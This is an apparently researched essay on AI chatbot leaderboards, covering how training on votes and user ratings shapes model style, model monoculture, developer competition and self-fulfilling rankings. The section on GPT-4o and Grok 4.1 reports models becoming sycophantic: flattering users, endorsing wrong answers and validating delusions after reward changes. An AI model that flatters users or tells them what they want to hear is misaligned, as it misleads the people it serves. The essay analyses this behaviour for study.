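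A controlled test would train two copies of one model in the same way, except that one copy would be rewarded for vote-winning style. Voters would then compare the copies, and experts would check both for mistakes. Maverick is suggestive because it comes close to this design, with two versions of one model that had different stated purposes, but too much else could have differed between them.

The style that won votes didn't please everyone, either. The newsletter Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) called the arena version's character "juvenile" and found the public version's tone reasonable. Since Meta didn't release the version it had tuned for voters, this part of the loop affected its advertising more than the model most people used. Arena's rules now require developers to release the model they tested if they want a score before launch. Developers who do so would pass the style on to users.

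### Flattery in GPT-4o and Grok 4.1

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, such as by praising a bad plan or agreeing with a mistaken belief. It's a more serious worry than length because users can see that an answer is long but may not notice that it is flattering.

The most fully documented case involved user ratings rather than a leaderboard. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

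For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer is ahead by 0.4 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If their share rises to 40% and users' taste stays the same, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2, and training will make flattery more common.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small share of users tried it and seemed to like it, so OpenAI decided to launch. This is probably the most important part of the story for leaderboards, because OpenAI had used people's immediate reactions both to train the model and to check it, so the check had the same blind spot. A developer who trains on Arena's votes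 and then picks a version by its Arena score has the same problem.

The comparison has limits. A thumbs-up rates one answer, often in the middle of a personal conversation, while an Arena voter compares two anonymous answers. Seeing a frank answer next to a flattering one might make the flattery easier to spot. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It hasn't published a version of the update without the user ratings, which would show how much they contributed.

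Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. According to the announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other AI models as the reward models. The version that reasons before answering then ranked first on the LMArena leaderboard with 1483 points, and the version that answers immediately ranked second with 1465. The previous model, Grok 4, had ranked 33rd.

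Sycophancy rose at the same time, even though xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a test in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, such as nitrogen for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate. The rate of sycophantic answers rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 23% for the non-reasoning version.

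Grok 4.1 differed from Grok 4 in many ways besides sycophancy, so the numbers don't show that flattery took Grok from 33rd place to first. xAI writes that it had also worked on reducing factual errors, and the less sycophantic of the two Grok 4.1 versions had the higher arena score. Nothing in the announcement suggests that xAI trained on Arena's votes. The rise in sycophancy could be a side effect of using AI judges to optimize personality. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of such judges, found that their preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

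xAI's next figures suggest that the problem is at least partly fixable. For Grok 4.20, from April 2026, the company had a language model look for undesirable behavior during training and lowered the reward when it found any. On the test with the misleading suggestion, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model changed its answer in 3% to 4% of cases, less often than Grok 4. It also validated users' delusions in 2% of audit scenarios, down from 8% for Grok 4.1.

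A subtler test shows no such progress. xAI takes a real question, such as what the model thinks of UFO sightings, and asks it twice, once adding that the user believes in aliens and once that the user doesn't. Grok 4's answers differed substantially in 36% of these pairs, and Grok 4.20's in 35% or 38%, depending on the mode. So the training seems to have fixed the plain factual cases without changing how much the model adapts to a user's opinions. Some of that adaptation may be harmless, but it's the kind that voters would find hardest to notice. xAI gives no arena score in the card, so we can't tell from it whether the model lost votes by being less sycophantic.

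### How alike are different models' answers?

If voters were pushing all developers the same way, different companies' models should give increasingly similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that they already do. In its main example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. The paper reports that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

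Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and a nearly identical prompt. They had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to, counting every comparison when an answer made several. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The original authors had also shared answers from 43 open-weight models with them. A river appeared in 90.2% of those answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

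So the answers show one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, rather than two clusters. This corrects the earlier paper, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, but it hardly makes the models look more varied. Most of the rare metaphors come from a few models that tend to offer several at once. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the variety was equivalent to having fewer than two equally common metaphors.

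Their objection to the paper's broader measurements is more damaging. *Artificial Hivemind* converts each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close two embeddings are. Identical answers score 1, and the paper treats scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline is pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt will share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if they express quite different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8.

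That doesn't explain all of the similarity, because the original paper's same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often. But a good deal of what the paper measured comes from answering the same question. Time was also a favorable example, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, food and the Internet. Neither study collected metaphors from people, so nobody knows whether 750 human answers would be much more diverse.

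Both studies concern ideas more than style. Two answers could both use the river image and still differ completely in length, formatting and warmth. The studies also compare models at one point in time, whereas a feedback loop should make models more alike over successive generations.

### Why models might sound alike

Models may have learned the same habits because developers train them on heavily overlapping collections of web pages and books. People were comparing time to a river long before language models existed. If shared training text were the main cause, models would already be similar before post-training, and votes would explain little of the similarity. Comparing models before and after post-training would be a simple way to check.

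Developers also train models on text written by other models. OpenAI says it fine-tunes on ideal answers written by humans or existing models, but doesn't say whose models. Meta trained Maverick with a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, as its teacher. This kind of training passes a company's style from one of its models to another, and it could also spread one developer's habits to other companies' models, even if voters didn't care about those habits. Leaderboards can add to this, because a dataset of battles contains the models' answers as well as the votes. For example, the Cohere copies in the 2025 audit learned from answers that other companies' models had given on Arena.

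The third possibility is that raters prefer what is familiar, and training amplifies the preference. The amplification can be large. When reinforcement learning includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best the model can do is to choose each answer with a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × exp(r/β),

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts out comparing time to a river in half of its answers, and raters prefer those answers just 55% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a reward advantage of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the odds of a river rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its share goes from 50% to 88%. With twice the penalty, it goes to 73%.

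The same arithmetic applies to length, headings or a cheerful opening. A mild preference among voters can be enough to make a feature nearly universal. If several developers train on raters who share that preference, their models can all end up using it in most answers, even if the developers don't copy each other.

The available evidence can't show whether models default to the river metaphor because of common phrases in the training text or because of raters' taste. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so the models can still produce other answers, but that would be true under either explanation. No measurement shows that voters like river metaphors, so there is little basis for blaming the leaderboard for this default.

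Length and warmth are different, because Arena's own data show that longer and warmer answers win more votes. A leaderboard whose voters favor long answers, and reward models that learn this preference from the votes or from arena scores, give developers an incentive to make answers longer, which shared training text does not. Not every developer has responded to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a more neutral style, rose noticeably when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone, which means its style had been losing it votes. Zuckerberg called it "a great model" and said it was nowhere near the top of Arena. Anthropic may have judged that its customers, many of them programmers, had different preferences from Arena's voters.

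Companies with huge numbers of users may also settle on a common style without a leaderboard. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. A model tuned to the average reaction of those people would face much the same pressure as one tuned to Arena.

A variant of Cohere's experiment could isolate the effect of votes. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the winning answers from Arena's battles and another on the losing ones, then compare their answers' length, tone and range of ideas. Both copies would learn from other models' text, so any difference between them would come from the voters' choices.

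## Do competing developers end up with the same strengths?

Two models can write in much the same style and still be good at different things. A leaderboard could reduce these differences too, because model developers compete for votes on the same mix of requests. If many users ask for code, every developer has a reason to work on coding. But a developer whose model is unusually good at fiction may gain more votes from further improving its fiction than from bringing its coding up to average.

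Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model both forces mathematically and examine two and a half years of arena scores. They find that the leading models have moved much closer together in overall strength, while developers have kept some distinct strengths. The evidence for the first finding is stronger.

### Dividing investment among abilities

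In the model, each developer decides how much to invest in each of several abilities. A production function turns this investment into ability levels, and it differs between developers because one may, for instance, have better code to train on and another better fiction. For each ability, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two developers' levels into a win rate. Each developer maximises its average win rate against its rivals, weighted by how much each ability counts towards the overall result, minus the cost of its investment.

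Raman and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing its own investment. They measure monoculture by the cosine of the angle between two developers' lists of ability levels. The cosine is 1 if the lists are proportional, even if one developer is stronger overall, as with (2, 1) and (4, 2). It is 0 if the developers have no abilities in common.

Suppose two developers compete in coding and writing, which have equal weight. Investing x in an ability gives a level of a × ln(1 + x), where a is the developer's productivity in that ability. Each unit of investment costs the equivalent of 1/18 of the total win rate. If both developers have a productivity of 1 in both abilities, they can have the same solution, in which each invests 1.25 in coding and 1.25 in writing and the cosine between their profiles is 1. Raman and colleagues also prove that, if the equilibrium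 is stable enough, slightly different production functions lead to only slightly different profiles.

In the paper's example, developer A's productivity is 1 in coding and 1/4 in writing, and B's is the reverse. At equilibrium, A invests 1 unit in coding and nothing in writing, while B does the opposite. A wins 2/3 of the coding battles and 1/3 of the writing battles. Whether A would gain by changing course depends on what a little more investment in each ability would bring. If A's win rate for an ability is p, a small rise in its level increases that win rate by p(1 − p) times as much, which is 2/9 for both coding and writing.

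| A's next investment | Rise in level per unit | Rise in overall win rate per unit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1/2 | 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Writing | 1/4 | 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36 | 1/18 |

For A, the gain from more coding would only just cover its cost, and the gain from writing would cover half its cost. The reverse is true for B, so A specialises completely in coding, B specialises completely in writing, and the cosine is 0.

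A would start investing in writing if its productivity there were above 1/2. More generally, if each developer invests s units in its specialty, complete specialisation lasts only if each is at least 1 + s times as productive in its specialty as in the other ability. That means twice as productive when s = 1, and ten times if cheaper investment raised s to 9. Larger budgets therefore make specialisation harder to sustain, because a developer uses up the easy gains in its specialty while those in the other ability remain.

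### Different developers with the same profile

Very different production functions can still lead to monoculture. In the paper's counterexample, two kinds of spending, called data and staff here, each raise both abilities. Coding now has a weight of 35% and writing 65%, and costs rise with the square of total spending.

| Developer and spending | Effect on coding | Effect on writing |
|---|---|---|
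| A, data | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A, staff | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| B, data | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| B, staff | 0.60 | 0.15 |

At equilibrium, A spends only on staff and B only on data. A's levels are 0.022 in coding and 0.326 in writing, and B's are 0.021 and 0.292. The cosine between the two companies' levels is 0.99999 despite their different spending, because writing counts for nearly twice as much as coding and each company has a good way to improve it.

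This result depends heavily on the weights. By a rough calculation, raising the weight of coding from 35% to 36% would be enough for B to start spending on staff. With equal weights, both developers would buy some of each, and the cosine would fall to about 0.89. Whoever sets a leaderboard's weights therefore has some influence over how similar the models become. On Arena, the users mostly set them through their requests.

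### Developers' profiles in the arena data

Raman and colleagues collected Arena's published scores for 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. They used eight categories: coding, maths, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations, and English. For each date, they took the category scores of each developer's highest-rated model and subtracted the model's overall strength and the average for each category.

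Suppose developer A scores 1500 in coding and 1460 in writing, while developer B scores 1400 and 1440. A averages 1480, which is 60 points more than B. Both categories average 1450, so only the developers' averages need to be subtracted. That leaves A with +20 in coding and −20 in writing, and B with −20 and +20. These remainders are the developers' profiles.

The average cosine similarity between two developers' profiles was −0.048, compared with −0.051 when Raman and colleagues shuffled the remainders randomly among developers within each category. They conclude there is little evidence of a profile common to all developers.

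However, this comparison could hardly have detected a shift shared by all developers. If every company moved its effort from writing to coding, the change would appear in the category averages, not in the remainders. The remainders in each category also add up to zero across developers, which makes the average cosine between developers slightly negative. With about 20 developers and equally large remainders, it has to be about −0.05, whether the developers' strengths are very different or nearly identical with remainders that are mostly noise.

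Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, describe a more general version of this problem. They studied whether 72 models gave the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions more often than expected. The models seemed strongly correlated when the expected rate accounted only for each model's accuracy. When it also accounted for some questions being harder than others, most of the correlation disappeared. But the estimates of difficulty came from the same models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the method treated shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard, and the models seemed almost unrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models.

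The pattern of the remainders is more informative than their average cosine. Some developers resemble each other, and Raman and colleagues point out four groups:

| Developers | Relatively strong in | Relatively weak in |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft | Maths | Creative writing, several turns |
| NVIDIA, Amazon | English, coding | Creative writing |
| Google, Meta | Creative writing, several turns | Coding, maths |
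| OpenAI, Anthropic | Instruction following, longer queries | English |

These strengths are relative to each developer's own overall level, so a Google model could count as weak at coding and still code better than an IBM model.

Some strengths and weaknesses also last. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 had the same sign in every quarter. For example, Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in English. If the signs were random each quarter, fewer than one combination would do this on average. The quarters aren't independent, since a model can stay at the top of its developer's range for several quarters, but 29 is still far too many to be explained by noise alone.

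Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses scores on standard benchmarks and provides independent evidence of company-specific strengths. A single general dimension accounted for about half of the variation. A second, much weaker one separated models that were good at acting as agents from models that were good at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and OpenAI's at the other. The arena data put the two companies in the same group, so which companies look alike depends on what the tests cover.

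The size of the remainders is probably the best measure of monoculture here, because the remainders would shrink toward noise if all developers had the same relative strengths. They grew at first and then shrank, both for the 14 developers present in every quarter and for the full set. So developers have recently become less specialised, though not identical. Larger budgets could explain the change, as in the coding and writing example. The differences between categories may also have shrunk because all the differences between models did.

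### Catching up

Raman and colleagues next examined 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. In each category, they compared the old model's gap to the best rival with the new model's improvement, adjusting for the developer's usual level and for general progress that quarter. A 10-point larger gap predicted 4.8 points more improvement (standard error 1.2).

Some of this could be regression to the mean. If the old model was unlucky with its votes and scored 5 points too low in coding, its gap looks 5 points too large, which makes its successor's improvement look 5 points too large as well. To measure this, Raman and colleagues randomly split 116,257 battles into two halves and scored the same models on each. A gap that was 10 points larger in one half predicted about 1 point of false improvement in the other. The battles covered only four months and three of the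 eight categories, but the effect of luck seems too small to explain the 4.8 points.

Training involves luck too, and this test can't detect it. Suppose a developer is usually 20 points behind in coding, but one model is 35 points behind because a training run went badly. If the next model is back to 20 points behind, the developer will seem to have caught up by 15 points, even though its priorities haven't changed. The test would miss this because both halves of the votes would correctly show the weak model as weak. Such fluctuations could account for much or even all of the 4.8 points.

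A further result makes this explanation more plausible. When Raman and colleagues separated the two parts of the gap, developers improved more where their own previous model had been weak, but not where the best rival was especially strong. A return to the developer's usual level would produce this pattern. So would diminishing returns, since weak areas have more room for improvement. The result gives little support to the idea that developers try to catch the leader in each category.

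It is easier to show that the overall gaps narrowed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place, averaged over the categories, shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth shrank by 66%. Listing more models would bring tenth place closer to first even if no developer caught up, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

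Diminishing returns can close gaps even if the leader spends as much as everyone else. Under the formula ln(1 + x), a developer that has invested 100 units wins 90% of battles against one that has invested 10. After each invests another 100, the leader wins only 64%. Raman and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, assuming that developers keep enough capacity to improve wherever they are behind.

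Use has also spread out. Raman and colleagues analysed traffic on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, and matched 71% of it to models on Arena. Models within 150 points of the leader received 70% of the traffic. The effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure is 2 if two companies split the traffic equally and 1.2 if they split it 90 to 10.

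This doesn't show that customers chose models for their different strengths. Identical models could also divide a market, and customers may care more about price or speed. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and automatic routers, not people, choose the model for some of its traffic.

Raman and colleagues say their results don't show that evaluation caused any of these patterns. Developers could have caught up by hiring each other's staff, reading the same research or training on stronger models' answers, and there is no similar industry without leaderboards to use as a comparison.

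### Whether winning votes rewards useful differences

If developers specialise, users can choose the best model for each task. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that competing for win rates can discourage specialisation even when it would benefit users.

Suppose an existing model is worth 5 points to users on each of two tasks, and a new developer can divide 12 points between the tasks. Users choose a model for each task according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so they sometimes pick the worse one. If the developer puts 6 points into each task, users choose the new model 73% of the time. If it puts all 12 into one task, users almost always choose the new model for that task and almost never for the other, for an average of 50%. A developer that wants to be chosen as often as possible will therefore build the all-rounder. But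 users would get an expected total of 17.0 points across the two tasks if it built the specialist, compared with 11.5 if it built the all-rounder.

The difference arises because a win counts the same however large the margin. A model that is 4 points better already wins 98% of the time, so further improvement hardly affects its win rate, though users still benefit. Weaker developers instead have an incentive to specialize. With only 8 points to divide, the newcomer wins 48% of the time as a specialist and 27% as an all-rounder.

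Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being chosen by the value of its answer. With 12 points, the specialist would then score 12.0 and the all-rounder 8.8. A leaderboard using this measure would need voters to rate how good an answer is, perhaps from one to five stars, and people are often less accurate at this than at choosing between two answers.

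The benefit may also be smaller in practice, since there is a limit to how good a model can be at any one thing. In a simulation based on a benchmark of 13 conversational tasks, each scored out of 10, the newcomer had 120 points to divide among the tasks. It maximised its weighted win rate by scoring 10 on 12 tasks and 0 on the last, so it was not a narrow specialist. Specialisation helps only people who switch between models or use a router such as Arena's Max. Someone who pays for a single subscription may be better off with an all-rounder.

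Some markets reward difference more directly. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) had language models play Scattergories, a word game where only correct, unique answers earn points. Raghavan argues that such competition favors diverse models, so monoculture is unlikely to last. That could apply to writers or advertisers who need to stand out from others using AI. It applies less well to Arena, where a voter sees only two answers and can't reward one for differing from what the other 400 models would have written.

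### One ranking for users who disagree

The examples so far have assumed that users agree on which answer is better, apart from random mistakes. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues consider what happens when they don't. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. Each model then wins 60% of its battles against every model below it in the majority's order, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is also A to F. A user from the minority who tries the top three models gets the three they like least, and their favorite, F, is ranked last.

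This can't be determined from the votes alone. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population, of ten groups with different tastes, that produces exactly the same win rates for every pair of models. In that population, everyone's favorite is A, B or C, so the same top three suits them all.

To protect large minorities, Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on it. In the example, the top three fail because 40% of users, more than 1/3, prefer F to all of them. Replacing C with F makes the list stable, since everyone then has their favorite on it. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models form a locally stable list for every k.

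They tested the condition in a simulation based on Arena's public votes from 2025. The simulation had 20 models and 20 groups of users, and each group's preferences were based on the ranking for one category of prompts. When users within a group mostly agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking did not meet the condition for the top four or the top five models. The rankings from their own two methods met it at every cutoff.

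The failures were probably less serious than they sound. An early preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in two categories that together made up 30% of the simulated users, but the Bradley–Terry ranking put it sixth. Since 30% is more than a quarter but less than a third, this would explain why the ranking failed at four and five but not at three. The finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, however, so users without their favorite could still have found its successor.

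The simulation also treats categories of prompts as groups of people. But the same person may ask for both code and poems, and separate rankings for coding and writing would serve that person well. Local stability matters more when people want different answers to the same request, such as a blunt reply or a gentle one. Finding such groups would require several votes from each user. In sample runs, one of the new methods used a median of 24 comparisons per simulated user, and the other, which has no strong theoretical guarantee, used 5.

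There is some evidence that a range of models serves people with different preferences better than a single top model does. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) found that combinations of models from several providers matched the preferences of demographic groups substantially better than the best single model. Adding just one or two providers also greatly improved coverage of the worst-served group.

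A locally stable ranking could encourage developers to provide that range. Under the Bradley–Terry ranking in the six-model example, the developer of F can rise only by making its model more like A, which would leave 40% of users without the model they prefer. Under a locally stable ranking, F would already be in the top three, and its developer would have a reason to keep it different from A.

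## Do rankings bring about the order they report?

A ranking is self-fulfilling if publishing a different order would have led to a different later order. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, but luck with the votes puts A 7 points ahead on Arena, and A's successor leads a year later. The ranking was self-fulfilling only if B's successor would have led instead had Arena published B on top.

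By this definition, a leaderboard can change every model on it without being self-fulfilling. For example, all developers might respond to Arena by making their models' answers longer, and the order could stay as it would have been otherwise. Whether a leaderboard counts as self-fulfilling can also depend on when we check, since a mistaken order might last for one generation of models and be gone by the third.

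Arena shows voters the models' names only after they vote, so they can't choose a model because they know it's popular. A published rank can therefore affect later votes only by changing the models or the voters. A high rank may bring a developer data, users and money, which it can use to build a better successor. Developers may also fit their training rewards to the ranking, so that later models resemble the leading ones. Or people who use the leading models every day may come to like the way those models write.

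### Data, users and money

A higher position on the page does attract more clicks, at least in web search. *Performative Power* (2022), which proposes a way to measure how far a platform can steer its users, cites a study of search ads. Those in the second slot were clicked 2.33% of the time, and the first slot added 0.48 percentage points, or 21%. The effect can be larger for the search results themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomized experiment, run through a browser extension, in which consistently moving the top result down changed its traffic by up to 66%.

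Choosing a language model is a bigger decision than clicking on a link, and a company can try several models before it pays for one. So first place on a leaderboard probably has less influence on careful buyers, though it could have a large influence on people who just want to know which chatbot is best.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested whether false popularity can become real. They ran an online music market where 12,207 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. They inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted order didn't take over the whole market.

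This is close to the comparison the definition requires, but more downloads don't make a song better, while extra users might make a language model's successor better by bringing in money or useful conversations. On the other hand, the music listeners could see the download counts while they chose, whereas Arena's voters choose blind.

The evidence that rank brings money is mostly testimony. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) writes that AI labs promote new models with coding benchmark scores and that companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. Willison made a similar observation about investors and Arena in 2025. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, also addresses the link between benchmarks and funding. This link is hard to study because investors can try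 the models too. If they fund the developer of the top model, they may be responding to the quality that won it votes rather than to its rank.

Arena's own finances are better documented. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. Arena's annualized revenue was $30 million in January 2026 and $100 million in June, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) adds that this income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January, when it raised $150 million, and at $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million.

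These figures show that customers will pay for Arena's feedback, but not that a high rank brings a developer money, because a developer can buy an evaluation whatever its rank. A loop could form if a high rank brings in funds that pay for more evaluations, and those evaluations help the next model win votes. This loop should matter most for small companies, since large ones can afford the service anyway. Data could create a similar loop, because Arena shows leading models more often, which gives their developers more prompts.

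Rankings can be self-fulfilling even when followers catch up. There is evidence that followers do catch up. For example, the gap between first and tenth place roughly halved between July 2024 and September 2026. But suppose that with each new release, first place brings 10 extra points of improvement and the follower closes half of the existing gap. If model A starts 2 points ahead, its lead grows to 11 points, then 15.5, then 17.75, and approaches 20. If model B starts 2 points ahead instead, its lead grows in the same way. In general, the lead approaches b/c, where b is the bonus from first place and c is the share of the gap that the follower closes with each release. Faster catching up therefore makes the lead smaller but doesn't change which model leads.

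If B's developer would gain over 10 points more per release than A's without any help from rank, B eventually takes first place, whichever order Arena publishes. Luck in training can also reverse the order. If luck moves each new model's score up or down with a standard deviation of 15 points, the follower has about a 17% chance of overcoming a 20-point lead at the next release. If it does, it then gets the bonus. If the follower closes 80% of the gap instead of half, the lead settles at 12.5 points and the chance rises to about 28%.

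When rivals can catch up, an early lead has less effect, mainly because luck can erase it more easily. The small gaps near the top of Arena's table suggest that first place doesn't bring a large advantage that rivals can't match, though they don't rule out a small one.

### Rewards fitted to the ranking

When a reward model is calibrated to a leaderboard, the published order can directly determine which answers a new model learns from. In the earlier calibration example, the reward model scored O, an overrated model, 1.39 higher than R, the reference model, on every prompt. After a correction based on O's 56-point deficit on the leaderboard, every label favored R.

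Now reverse the published scores, so that O is 56 points ahead. Its expected win rate is 58%, and the correction only needs to reduce the margin from 1.39 to 0.32. Every label still favors O. A developer using the first leaderboard would train its next model to prefer R's answers on every prompt, and one using the second would train it to prefer O's. (Real margins vary between prompts, so the switch would be less complete.)

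But this doesn't keep R's developer in the lead. If R led because it explained things clearly, it loses that advantage once its rivals learn to explain things just as clearly. Fitting rewards to the ranking tends to keep the same kind of answer winning, while making it easier for other companies to win with it.

New votes also correct mistakes. If Arena had wrongly put O ahead, models trained to answer like O would lose more battles than their rewards predicted, and O's own score would fall as more votes came in. The next calibration would then use a better ranking. The mistake would last only if something changed what counts as a win.

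A leaderboard could bring about the order it reports if a reward model replaced its voters. If a developer trained its model on the same reward model that scored it on the leaderboard, any habit that the reward model overrated would raise both the reward and the score, and there would be no human votes to check them against. AutoEval brings Arena closer to this situation, but its scores are provisional and human votes follow.

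### When voters' taste changes

The other way to change the standard is to change the voters. A simple model shows what this requires. Let the reward's weight on some feature, such as warmth, equal voters' taste for it, and let the models show as much warmth as the weight. Voters start with a taste of 0.2. After each generation of models, their taste becomes 0.2 plus a fraction, a, of the warmth the models show:

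next weight = 0.2 + a × current weight.

| Effect of exposure | Start | Next generation | Second | Third | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Voters come to like it more (a = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| Taste rises by as much as models show (a = 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Grows without limit |
| Voters tire of it (a = −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.13 |

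When a is between −1 and 1, the weight settles at 0.2/(1 − a), a performatively stable point like the one in the coin example.

When a = 0, training still makes the models warmer than they would have been without the reward, but voters judge them by the same standard as before. This kind of self-fulfilment doesn't occur, because it requires the standard to change as well as the models.

A change in the standard can change which model leads. Suppose model A's better content gives it a 0.3 advantage on the Bradley–Terry scale, while model B's answers are always one unit warmer. If the taste for warmth is 0.2, A leads by 0.1, or 17 points. If it rises to 0.4, B leads by 17 points, although A's advantage in content is the same.

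In this model, the loop exaggerates a taste that voters already had, but the early ranking has no lasting effect unless a is at least 1. If a were 0.5 and a faulty reward had started with a weight of 1.0, the weight would have fallen to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and eventually to the same 0.4.

That's because voters in this model always keep an underlying taste of 0.2. Real voters may not. If their new taste is the average of their current taste and what the models show, a mistake can become permanent. Suppose a faulty reward makes the models show 0.6 while taste is 0.2. Taste rises to 0.4. A reward corrected to match that taste then moves the models to 0.4 too, and both stay there. With a correct reward from the start, taste would have stayed at 0.2 and A would have kept its lead over B.

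Whether rankings bring about the order they report depends a lot on whether people have a fairly fixed idea of a good answer or learn it from the answers they see. Arena's data give a little evidence for a fixed idea, since longer answers had about the same advantage in April 2025 as in August 2024. But eight months may be too short to notice a slow drift.

Studies outside Arena suggest that using a language model can influence people in other ways. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, from 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a writing assistant that argued for one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve",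 became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release.

Neither study measured which of two answers people would prefer. Someone can pick up a word from ChatGPT and still find its answers too long. People may also tire of a style because they see it everywhere, in which case a is negative and the loop is self-limiting. The sign of a is unknown and could easily differ between features.

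Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a related idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, the looping effect, in which classifying people creates and changes the categories themselves. They note that their framework, performative prediction, doesn't capture this effect well. It probably doesn't capture changes in taste well either. It can describe a change in the votes, but its loss function doesn't distinguish voters who have learned to recognize better answers from voters who have just got used to the ones they were given.

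### How much influence does an operator have?

Performative power puts a number on a platform's ability to steer people. Let z(u) be what participant u does now, and z_f(u) what the same participant would do if the platform took action f. Then

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over participants of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how different the two outcomes are.

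For a leaderboard, one action might be to swap the first two rows. The distance is 1 for a visitor who would then choose a different model, and 0 otherwise. If 30 out of 1,000 visitors would choose differently, the operator's performative power is at least 0.03. It could be higher because some other change to the page might influence more people. In the advertising example, *Performative Power* uses the difference between the two slots to set a lower bound of 0.0048.

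A ranking can strongly influence a platform's own visitors without having a large effect on the market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google Search, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. They reduce the 66% effect from the browser experiment by a fifth to be conservative, and calculate that Google could influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. A similar calculation for Arena might start from a guess that 20% of a developer's potential customers look at the leaderboard. If ranking first instead of second made those people 21% more likely to choose the model, the developer would gain about 4% more customers, a worthwhile gain but far from enough to decide who builds the best model.

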